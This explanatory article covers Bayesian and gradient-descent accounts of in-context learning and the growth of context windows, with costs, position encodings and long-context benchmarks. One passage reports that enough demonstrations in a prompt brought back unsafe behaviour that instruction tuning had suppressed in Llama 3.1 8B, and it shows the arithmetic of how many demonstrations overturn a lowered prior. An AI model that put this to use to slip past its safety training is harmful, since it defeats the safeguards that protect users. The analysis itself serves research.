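Suppose that a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels and the model considers only two tasks. The usual sentiment task has a prior of 0.9 and gives each flipped label a probability of 0.2, because labels in real text are sometimes wrong. The flipped task has a prior of 0.1 and gives each flipped label a probability of 0.8. The odds of the flipped task start at 1 to 9. Each demonstration multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so after n demonstrations they are 4ⁿ to 9.

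| Demonstrations | Odds of the flipped task | Probability of the flipped task | Probability that the next label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 256 to 9 | 97% | 78% |

The last column cannot exceed 80%, because even the flipped task gives a flipped label only that probability. A stronger prior delays the change only slightly. If the usual task had a prior of 0.99, the flipped task would become more probable after four demonstrations instead of two. A correctly labelled review divides the odds of the flipped task by four, so random labels roughly cancel out. A task with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

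The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much context a model needs to recognise a task. If there are M equally probable tasks, the probability that the model gives to the whole text is an average over all of them, so it is at least 1/M of the probability that the right task alone would give. Not knowing the task therefore adds at most ln M nats to the loss over the whole text, or (ln M) / T per token in a text of T tokens. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a proof of a bound of this form for text from a mixture of transformers. With a million possible tasks, ln M is 13.8 nats, so the bound is 0.14 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.007 over 2,000. A model should therefore need little context to choose the right task, even from a very long list of known tasks. If accuracy still rises after hundreds of demonstrations, the model is probably getting something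 else from them, such as details of a task that was not on the list.

### Prompts that do not resemble training text

A prompt contains jumps, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that don't occur in ordinary biographies and could lead a model to misidentify the kind of text. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still works if each demonstration contains enough evidence to outweigh these jumps. They measure how much the right concept's predictions differ from a rival concept's at each token in a demonstration, including both inputs and labels, and add up the differences. If the sum exceeds the error from the start of the demonstration and the separator before it, the model's top choice becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows. Longer demonstrations help because they add evidence while the error stays the same.

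To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a set of artificial documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Five concepts generated the documents. Each was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token at each step. Transformers trained on these documents were more accurate when given more or longer demonstrations. Transformers trained on documents from a single concept, or on documents made of random transitions, did not learn from the prompt. Those trained on all five concepts also failed when the demonstrations came from a new concept, as one would expect if they were selecting among the concepts in their training data.

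The theory assumes that the model has matched its training text perfectly, so it does not explain why size should matter. In the experiments, a 16-layer transformer scored 84.7% and a 12-layer one scored 81.2%, although both had a loss of 1.33 nats on new documents. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that size can improve in-context learning even when the loss stays the same. The evidence is weak, because the margins of error overlap and the difference disappeared in the version of GINC with the largest vocabulary. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time without attention, scored 95.8% with a quarter as many parameters as the 16-layer transformer.

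The four-layer transformer did much worse, at 60.2%, but it was also undertrained. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) trained models of different depths with the same amount of computation, so the small ones made more passes through the data. With this training, a four-layer model reached almost the same loss as a 16-layer one. Models with one or two layers still showed no in-context learning on GINC.

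### A scaling law for demonstrations

Arora and colleagues turned the Bayesian account into a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next correct example after n demonstrations:

p(n) = Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn+1) / Σ ρₘ Pₘ^(Kn)

Both sums run over all the tasks, numbered m = 1 to M. The parameters have the following meanings:

- ρₘ is the prior probability of task m.
- Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to an example of the kind in the prompt.
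- K is the efficiency of in-context learning, or how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration.

To reduce the number of parameters, Arora and colleagues treat all the wrong tasks alike. With a plus sign for the right task and a minus sign for the others, the law becomes:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

The film-review example follows this law with ρ⁺ = 0.1, ρ⁻ = 0.9, P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.2 and K = 1. These values reproduce the last column of the table. With K = 2, the model would need half as many demonstrations to reach the same point. The derivation assumes that all demonstrations are equally informative, so the law describes an average prompt rather than any particular one.

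The main alternative is a power law, in which the loss after n demonstrations is C × n^(−α) plus a constant. The part of the loss above the constant shrinks by the same factor each time n doubles. By contrast, the Bayesian curve is nearly flat while a strong prior dominates, rises steeply once there is enough evidence to offset the prior, and levels off at P⁺.

Arora and colleagues fitted both laws, and two other curves that level off at both ends, to models trained on GINC and to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows each fit's typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

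| Law | GINC, fitted to all points | GINC, predicted from the first 5% of points | Gemma and Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law's clearest advantage is in predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. This advantage depends on simplifying the law, since the version with separate parameters for every pair of tasks had an error of 0.182 on the same test. On the Gemma and Llama models, the Bayesian law fitted better than the power law in six of seven cases, mostly by a small margin, and the logistic curve did slightly better on average. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behavior of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim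 to have proved that the models are Bayesian.

The law's parameters also suggest what further training changes. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GINC models on documents from only one of the five sources. After a modest amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that source, but the models kept most of what they had learned about the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, affected the prior and also lowered the probabilities the models gave to examples from every source, including the preferred one. All the laws then fitted less well.

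The same pattern appeared in a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning lowered the prior of unsafe behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought that behaviour back. The film-review example shows how this can happen. If training cut the prior of the flipped task a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, the flipped task would become more probable than the competing task after five demonstrations instead of two.

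This comparison covers only one pair of models and relies on treating the fitted parameters as real quantities inside the model. A logistic curve, which has no prior, fits the same data about as well. The unsafe behaviour was observed to return, but the claim that instruction tuning changed only the prior is an interpretation.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the error on some examples, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that an attention layer can have the same effect as one such step on the demonstrations in its prompt.

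Their basic case is linear regression, where the answer y is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x. The task is to find the weights w from n demonstrations. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives:

w = (η / n) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then:

prediction = (η / n) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

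An attention layer can compute this sum directly, provided it leaves out the softmax function that normally turns scores into proportions. This variant is called linear attention, and it works as follows:

1. Each demonstration is a single token that holds both its input xᵢ and its answer yᵢ.
2. The query is the new input x, and the keys are the inputs of the demonstrations. Comparing them gives the scores xᵢ · x.
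3. The values are the answers yᵢ. The layer multiplies each one by its score and adds up the results.
4. A final multiplication by η / n gives the prediction.

Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the new input is 3 and η is 0.5. The prompt contains three demonstrations.

| Demonstration | Score | Value | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 → 4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| −1 → −2 | −3 | −2 | 6 |

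The products add up to 36, and multiplying by 0.5 / 3 gives 6, the right answer. The layer has applied the rule without storing it or changing its own weights. It also subtracts its current predictions from the answers in the demonstrations, so that the next layer can reduce the remaining error. A stack of layers can therefore carry out several steps of gradient descent.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems, each with ten demonstrations. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. Its weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. The trained layer and gradient descent also behaved alike on inputs outside the training range,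 where both became less accurate.

Models with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient-descent steps and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Adding the other processing layers of a normal transformer let the model learn curves such as sine waves, because those layers first turned the input into features that a linear rule could use.

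In real prompts, an input and its answer occupy separate tokens. In another experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used this format to train a model with two attention layers. The first layer learned to copy each answer to the position of its input, and the second then performed one step of gradient descent. This resembles the two-stage process behind an induction head. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only part of what happens in larger models.

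### Does gradient descent happen in language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this research had shown only that some transformers can imitate gradient descent, not that ordinary pretraining produces such transformers. The small models were trained only on regression problems in a fixed format and tested on problems from the same family. Language models train on ordinary text, most of which is not a list of demonstrations.

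Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of the hand-made construction with those of LLaMA-7B. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries that produce queries and keys are zero, while LLaMA-7B's weights contain far fewer values near zero. This is a weak objection, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that many sets of weights produce the same result. If the model represents inputs in different coordinates, a matrix of mostly zeros can become one with hardly any and still do the same calculation.

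The order of the demonstrations is a better test. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but language models can give quite different answers when the same demonstrations are reordered. When Shen and colleagues put eight demonstrations from a set of news articles in ten different orders, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied in a way that did not match gradient descent or two common variants of it.

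Part of this sensitivity may arise because each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that models with this restriction depend more on order than models that can attend to the whole prompt. Under the restriction, the model processes the first demonstration without information from the others, but can use all of them when it processes the last. A model might therefore carry out an uneven, order-dependent version of gradient descent. The result still rules out an exact match with standard gradient descent.

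Shen and colleagues compared placing demonstrations in LLaMA-7B's prompt with fine-tuning all or selected parts of the model on the same demonstrations. Prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and how they compared varied with the dataset and the number of demonstrations. This is strong evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence against the account of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the layers train a small implicit model on features the network has already computed, because training that small model need not give the same result as fine-tuning the network's own weights.

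The evidence that language models learn from the prompt by a process equivalent to gradient descent is indirect. Their attention layers could do the calculation, and they have heads that copy information between neighbouring tokens. The function vectors that Wang, Wang and colleagues measured in Gemma were roughly weighted sums of a contribution from each demonstration, and a step of gradient descent is also such a sum. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

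### When extra layers help

If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a deeper model can take more steps. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, worked out when the extra steps help. They studied linear-attention models that learn linear regression from the prompt and are simple enough to solve mathematically.

In the simplest case, the inputs vary equally in all directions. The important quantity is α, the number of demonstrations divided by the number of values in each input. The table gives the squared error when the answers contain no noise, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

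| Demonstrations per input value (α) | Error with one layer | Error with unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 |

The error is 1 / (1 + α) with one layer and max(1 − α, 0) with unlimited layers. (The paper prints the one-layer error as 1 / (1 + α)², but its general formula gives the values above.) Depth helps most when there are about as many demonstrations as unknown weights. With very long prompts, one layer is enough, so more demonstrations can make up for a lack of layers, at least in this case.

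The result is similar when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as long as the pattern is the same in every prompt. During training, the model can store a correction for that pattern in its weights. A single step then gives the right answer if the prompt is long enough. But the correction is specific to the training data, and Bordelon and colleagues found that errors grew when the pattern changed, whatever the model's depth.

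Depth becomes essential when the inputs vary in different ways from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example with y = 2x, the learning rate of 0.5 was exactly right for the inputs 1, 2 and −1. If the prompt contains only 1 → 2 and −1 → −2, the inputs are less spread out and the same step is too small. One layer then predicts 3 for the new input instead of 6, two layers predict 4.5 and three predict 5.25. More demonstrations with the same spread would not help, because the prompt already contains enough information but the model needs more steps. A model trained on varied prompts cannot store one correction that suits them all, so it learns a general procedure that needs many layers.

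For this last case, Bordelon and colleagues derived a scaling law:

error ≈ a × t^(−β/(2+β)) + b × N^(−νβ) + c × L^(−β) + d × n^(−νβ)

Here t is the number of training steps, N is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each input), L is the number of layers and n is the number of demonstrations. The constants a, b, c and d set the size of each term. The exponent ν is larger when the inputs vary mainly in a few directions, and β is larger when the answer depends little on the directions in which the inputs vary least.

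Each resource reduces only its own term. If ν = 2 and β = 1, doubling the number of demonstrations cuts the last term to a quarter, and doubling the number of layers halves the third. Once the demonstration term is small, a longer prompt hardly matters, and the remaining terms depend on width, depth and training. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth grows in proportion to N^ν, so the ideal shape of a model depends on the data.

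In this solvable model, a larger network and a longer prompt therefore remove different sources of error. This may be why model size and prompt length have different effects in language models, but the exponents do not carry over because they describe linear regression on synthetic data. Bordelon and colleagues also trained models with ordinary softmax attention on such regression problems and found that depth still helped.

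### How varied the training tasks must be

A model can do well on regression prompts either by learning to solve regression problems or by memorising the ones it was trained on. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) explains when a model switches between the two. The model it studies has one layer of linear attention, and each training prompt uses one of k different tasks, each a set of d weights.

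The test is how much worse the model does on new tasks than on training tasks. With long prompts, plenty of training data and no noise, the difference in error is 1 − k/d when the number of training tasks, k, is smaller than the number of weights in each task, d, and zero otherwise. If each task has 100 weights, a model trained on 50 tasks has an additional error of 0.5 on new tasks, while a model trained on more than 100 does equally well on both. The transition is sharp because 100 varied tasks are enough to cover every direction in which the weights can differ.

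Reaching this point also requires the number of demonstrations per prompt to grow in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d².

Letey compares this with a predictor that assumes every new task is one of the k training tasks, as a strict Bayesian learner would if its prior covered only those tasks. This predictor is optimal on the training tasks, but it improves much more slowly on new ones as k grows. A transformer with softmax attention and the usual additional layers switched about as sharply as the linear model. So on regression, attention learns something more general than a list of training tasks.

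### Telling the accounts apart

The failure of GINC models on new concepts fits a learner that chooses from a list of concepts seen in training, whereas the regression models learned a method that also works for new tasks. Language models fall between the two, since they can continue unfamiliar patterns but do so less well with rare tokens. These results don't settle whether models learn from the prompt by Bayesian inference, because a Bayesian learner whose prior covers every possible set of regression weights can also learn a task that never occurred in training. In linear regression with a Gaussian prior, the best Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, and stopping gradient descent early gives similar results. The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts can therefore describe the same model, since the first concerns what the model infers and the second concerns how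 it calculates.

Several well-known findings fit both the Bayesian and the gradient-descent accounts. Accuracy rises with the number of demonstrations and then levels off, and consistently flipped labels shift the model's answers towards the flipped rule. Each demonstration adds a separate contribution to the log odds in Bayesian updating and to the weights in gradient descent.

Neither account in its simplest form explains sensitivity to order, because multiplying probabilities or averaging errors gives the same result in any order. Transformers trained on GINC, a dataset that Xie and colleagues designed around Bayesian inference, were sensitive to order too, with accuracy differing by 10 to 40 points between arrangements of the same four demonstrations. Sensitivity to order therefore does not by itself show that the Bayesian account is wrong, since the model may only be approximating the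 calculation imperfectly.

The shape of the learning curve could be more informative. A Bayesian learner with a strong prior for one task should change its answers little at first, then switch quickly to another task. A weaker prior should make the switch earlier without changing the final accuracy. Gradient descent on a regression problem has no such delay because the first step already changes the prediction. Different scaling laws fit the existing curves from language models almost equally well, which shows that the curves are too noisy to decide between the two theories.

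Another possible test is to include every demonstration twice. A Bayesian learner that treats the copies as new evidence would become more confident. In the film-review example, repeating the two flipped demonstrations once would raise the probability of the flipped task from 64% to 97%. Gradient descent on the average error would give the same prediction, because repeating every example leaves the average unchanged. A Bayesian learner that recognised the copies would not change its prediction either, so only an increase in confidence would clearly favour the Bayesian account over gradient descent.

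## How context windows grew from 2,048 tokens to millions

More demonstrations can help a model only if they fit in its context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens in 2020. In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a standard window of 128,000 tokens, a million in a limited preview and 10 million in research experiments. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Our next-generation model* (2024) that a million tokens is about seven novels. Anthropic offered a million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. In March 2026, Willison reported that two newer Claude models offered the same window at the standard price per token.

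Context windows had stayed short because long prompts need a lot of computation and memory, and because models trained on short texts do not work well at positions beyond those seen in training.

### What a long prompt costs

Both requirements are easy to estimate from GPT-3's published dimensions. The model has 96 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers in every layer. Half of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, but the following figures assume full attention in every layer.

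| Prompt length | Token pairs compared | Attention's share of the computation | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 2.1 million | 1% | 9.7 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 40% | 470 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 500 billion | 87% | 4.7 TB |

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the prompt length. Going from 2,048 to a million tokens makes the prompt 488 times as long but multiplies the comparisons by about 238,000.

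The total computation grows much less, by a factor of about 3,700, because each token also has to pass through all the model's weights. That takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion for GPT-3, however long the prompt is. Comparing a token with one earlier token and adding in the earlier token's value takes only about 4.7 million operations over all the layers. Attention is a small part of the computation in a short prompt, but for a token with about 74,000 others before it, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined.

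The memory cost comes from writing the answer, because each new token has to attend to the keys and values of all the tokens before it. To avoid computing these again at every step, the model stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. With one key and one value per layer, each as wide as the model, GPT-3 would store

2 × 96 × 12,288 = 2,359,296 numbers per token

At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so the cache takes up 4.7 MB per token. A million-token cache would fill the memory of 59 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 GB each. The weights take up 350 GB, but many users can share them, whereas each conversation needs its own cache. The chips also have to read through the cache for every token they generate, so a long prompt slows down the answer.

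### Computing attention in blocks

A simple program for attention writes down the score of every pair of tokens before it applies softmax. For a million tokens, that table would take 2 TB for a single attention head. FlashAttention, a widely used method, avoids it by working through the text in blocks. If sᵢ is the score for token i and vᵢ is its value, the result of attention is

output = Σ e^(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ e^(sᵢ)

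The program can build up both sums one block at a time. It computes the scores for a block, adds the block's contribution to each sum, and discards the scores. To keep the numbers from becoming too big, it subtracts the largest score so far from each score, and it rescales the two sums whenever it finds a larger one. The result is the same as ordinary attention's, apart from rounding.

This avoids storing the score table and eliminates many slow transfers between the chip's processor and its memory. However, the program still compares every pair of tokens, and the KV cache stays the same size.

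### Sharing keys and values between heads

In GPT-3, each of the 96 heads in a layer has its own keys and values. Many later models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. If GPT-3 had 8 sets per layer instead of 96, its key-value cache would be one-twelfth the size, about 390 GB for a million tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses grouped-query attention, needs much less cache memory per token than GPT-3, although it has more than twice as many parameters. The start-up Magic calculated that the model would need 638 H100s for the cache alone with a prompt of 100 million tokens (quoted in Willison, 2024). That is about 0.5 MB per token, roughly a ninth of the figure for GPT-3. Magic said that its own LTM-2-mini, which replaces ordinary attention with a different algorithm, needed only a small fraction of one H100 for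 a prompt of the same length.

### Sparse attention

Block-by-block computation and shared keys leave the number of comparisons unchanged. Sparse attention reduces it by having each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest version uses a fixed pattern, such as the last few hundred tokens. This takes little computation, but information from the start of a long document can reach the end only in steps, over several layers.

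Newer methods choose which tokens to attend to based on their content, but finding the relevant ones can require looking at all of them. If the selection step compares every pair of tokens, even in a simplified way, the compute it needs still grows with the square of the context length.

The AI company Subquadratic uses a method in which the computation for both the selection and attention steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), an attention layer in Savant needs 23 times fewer operations than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times fewer at 4 million. Savant begins its answer after 10.3 seconds for a prompt of a million tokens and after 45 seconds for 4 million. Four times the text therefore takes 4.4 times as long, but it would take 16 times as long if the time grew with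 the square of the length.

Unlike exact methods, sparse attention has a selection step that can skip a token that matters. The layer then cannot use that token, even though it is inside the window.

### Teaching a model about distant positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs information about each token's position. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each of its 2,048 positions. It had no list for position 2,049, so more memory alone would not have lengthened its window.

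Most current open models use rotary position encoding instead. It divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their rotation angles affects the score, so position matters only through the distance between the two tokens. The comparison works the same way at positions 10 and 15 as at positions 10,010 and 10,015.

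The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a common version with 128 numbers per head, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees per token, while the slowest needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn. During training on texts of 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than 14 degrees. Two tokens 8,000 positions apart would give that pair an angle of 53 degrees, which never occurred in training.

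Position interpolation solves this by compressing the positions. To make the window four times as long, developers divide every position by four, so the angle of 53 degrees becomes 13 and falls within the familiar range. But neighbouring tokens then differ by only 14 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57, which makes their order harder to tell. Later methods therefore compress the slow pairs more than the fast ones, and one of these, LongRoPE, has extended windows beyond two million tokens. ALiBi uses no rotation and instead lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with the distance between the tokens.

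### Further training on long documents

After stretching the positions, developers usually train the model further on long texts so that it learns to use the stretched positions. The open model OLMo 3, for example, had a window of 8,000 tokens after the second stage of its pretraining and 65,000 after the third. Training on short texts first and longer ones later is also more efficient than training at full length throughout.

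Training at the full context length takes more compute even when the total number of tokens stays the same. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), training a 750-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens took 36 GPU-hours with a window of 512 tokens and 118 with a window of 32,768. The GPU-hours roughly tripled while the window grew 64-fold, because attention accounts for only part of the computation.

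Suitable training text is also scarce. Most documents are far shorter than a million tokens, and joining unrelated ones doesn't teach a model to use text from before the boundary. Developers therefore raise the share of long documents in the training data. Even within long texts, large distances between tokens are rarer than small ones. A text of a million tokens contains 999,999 pairs of adjacent tokens but only 100,000 pairs that are 900,000 tokens apart. Models therefore get much less training on long-range connections, which is one reason they may use less of their context windows than developers advertise.

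### Window sizes in late 2026

Leading closed models now commonly have a window of about a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*. A cloud provider's catalogue lists the same window for the model's successor, Fable 5.2 (EconoTimes, 2026).

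Smaller companies offer longer windows. Subquadratic's Savant, released on December 2, 2026, accepts 4 million tokens. Mirendil's coding model Fern accepts up to 10 million, enough for days of an agent's work (Mirendil, 2026). The start-up Refiant announced a 10-million-token window in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026).

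| Model | Context window in tokens | Length relative to GPT-3 | Token pairs relative to GPT-3, with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2,048 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 488 | 238,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 513 | 263,000 |
| SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | 1,953 | 3.8 million |
| Fern | 10,000,000 | 4,883 | 24 million |

The context window a customer gets can depend on the product as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a million-token window at standard prices in March 2026, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for subscribers who use it in chat.

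Some prices still reflect the cost of processing long prompts. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles the rate for the whole prompt if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 250,000 tokens therefore costs $2.50, and one of 900,000 tokens costs $18.

### Testing how much of the window a model uses

Developers can look up a model's advertised context window, but they need tests to measure its effective context length. In the best-known kind of test, researchers hide one fact (the "needle") in a long, mostly irrelevant text (the "haystack") and ask the model about it. They vary the length of the text and the position of the fact, and record how often the model answers correctly.

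A model can pass this test by matching the words of the question to a similar sentence. That is close to what induction heads do, and it says little about whether the model can work with a long document. Harder tests add some of the difficulties of real work:

- RULER has 13 tasks. Some ask for several hidden items at once, and others require the model to follow a chain such as "A is 5", "B equals A" and "C equals B" through a long text, or to find the most frequent words.
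- MRCR contains many nearly identical requests and answers in one long conversation. The model has to reproduce a particular one, such as the third of several poems about rain, so matching words is not enough.
- AA-LCR asks questions whose answers require combining information from several documents, with about 100,000 tokens of text in total.

Errors also compound when a question depends on several facts. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all the facts for a ten-fact question only about 60% of the time.

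Models with similar windows can differ widely on such tests. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* reports Subquadratic's own comparison of SubQ, its first model, with three others on the second version of MRCR. SubQ scored 83, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78, GPT-5.4 scored 39 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 23. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both accept about a million tokens, but they scored far lower than Opus 4.6, whose window is no larger.

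Savant scored 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens, but Subquadratic lists no other model's result at that length. The score is also an average over 13 tasks, so it could include a poor result on one of them. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over about 100,000 tokens, Savant scored 84.5%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 84.2% and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored 81.8%. Good reasoning at that length is therefore no longer unusual, even in models sold as cheaper alternatives to their makers' best ones, but these results don't show that the models reason equally well over a million tokens.

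### Results by length and position

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested four models from 2025 on Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a series of novels about 2 million tokens long. They shortened the text to ten different lengths for each model, up to the longest the model could take, and inserted a paragraph of invented facts at ten different depths. Because the facts were invented, the models could not answer from memory. Some questions asked for a fact as stated, and others required an inference from the facts.

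The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all depths.

| Model | Longest text | Stated facts, all lengths | Stated facts, longest text | Inferences, all lengths | Inferences, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 tokens | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 tokens | 96.4 | 89.0 | 95.8 | 88.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 tokens | 78.7 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 48.0 |
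| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 tokens | 99.4 | 99.0 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

The model with the longest window was also one of the two most reliable, so a model can have a long window and still use it well. GPT-5 mini did well up to about 100,000 tokens and then declined sharply. Claude Haiku 4.5 had trouble even at moderate lengths, especially with inferences.

The same two models' accuracy also depended on where the facts appeared in the text. When the facts were exactly halfway through, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stated facts dropped to about 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the right inference only about half the time when the facts were in the middle, and did better when they were near the end. Researchers have called this pattern "lost in the middle" since 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found stated facts almost equally well at every depth.

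The wording of the prompt can also change a model's effective context length. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili instructed GPT-5 mini to say so if the answer was not in the text, its accuracy on stated facts in the longest text fell from 89% to 72%. The model made up fewer answers, but it also reported facts as missing when they were in the text. If effective length requires 85% accuracy, GPT-5 mini's would reach the full 272,000 tokens only without this instruction.

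In another experiment, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the longest text in nine different patterns. GPT-5 mini answered all ten questions about stated facts when most of the facts were near the beginning and end, but none when they were clustered in the middle. The researchers attribute such failures to the difficulty of keeping track of scattered facts, which they distinguish from the effect of position. Claude Haiku 4.5's results support this explanation, because it made at most 20% of the inferences correctly even when the facts were near the ends. GPT-5 mini's result looks more like an effect of position. However, each pattern appeared in only one text per prompt, so the ten answers are not independent, and one unlucky arrangement could have affected them all.

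These are small or inexpensive models from 2025, and their successors do much better on multi-document questions. The results still show why a model shouldn't be judged by the size of its context window, or by its accuracy at one length and one position.

### When a longer training window makes a model worse

A longer window can also affect how well a model handles short prompts. Uzunoglu and colleagues noticed that the long-window versions of two families of open models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OLMo 3, tended to score lower on standard tests than the short-window versions, despite having more training. This comparison alone doesn't show that the longer window caused the lower scores, because further training of any kind can make a model lose some earlier skills.

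In August 2026 the same researchers published a more controlled experiment. They trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters from scratch, using seven context window sizes from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They trained each model on 10 billion tokens of long books from Project Gutenberg, in four passes over the same 2.5 billion, with the same number of weight updates. They then gave the models short tests without demonstrations or supporting documents.

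Results improved as the context window grew, then got worse. Scores on SuperGLUE and multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens, while loss on ordinary text was lowest at about 8,192. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes. The best window also seemed to depend on the length of the test items.

| Test | Average length of an item | Best training window | Window divided by item length |
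|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (loss) | 28 tokens | 512 | 18 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 tokens | 2,048 | 32 |
| LAMBADA (loss) | 88 tokens | 2,048 | 23 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 tokens | 2,048 | 15 |
| WikiSPAN (loss) | 504 tokens | 8,192 | 16 |

The ratios are rough because each window was twice as long as the one before, so the true optimum could lie between two of them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues explain the decline by how much knowledge a model needs to store in its weights. Suppose a novel mentions on page 10 that a character is a doctor, and this helps to predict a sentence on page 60. A model with a long window can look up the fact, but one with a short window has to predict the sentence from what it knows about doctors, novels and people in general, so training pushes it to store more of this knowledge. If looking things up is the easier way to reduce the loss, a model with a long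 window has less stored knowledge to use when it answers a short question without context.

In the first of several tests of this explanation, they filled long windows with unrelated 512-token passages, which left nothing useful to look up. The loss then hardly changed with window length, so long sequences alone were not the problem. Less varied updates might still explain part of the decline, though. Each update covered about a million tokens, which is 2,048 separate passages with the shortest window but only 32 long ones with the longest. Filling the long windows with unrelated passages restored that variety as well as removing the useful context.

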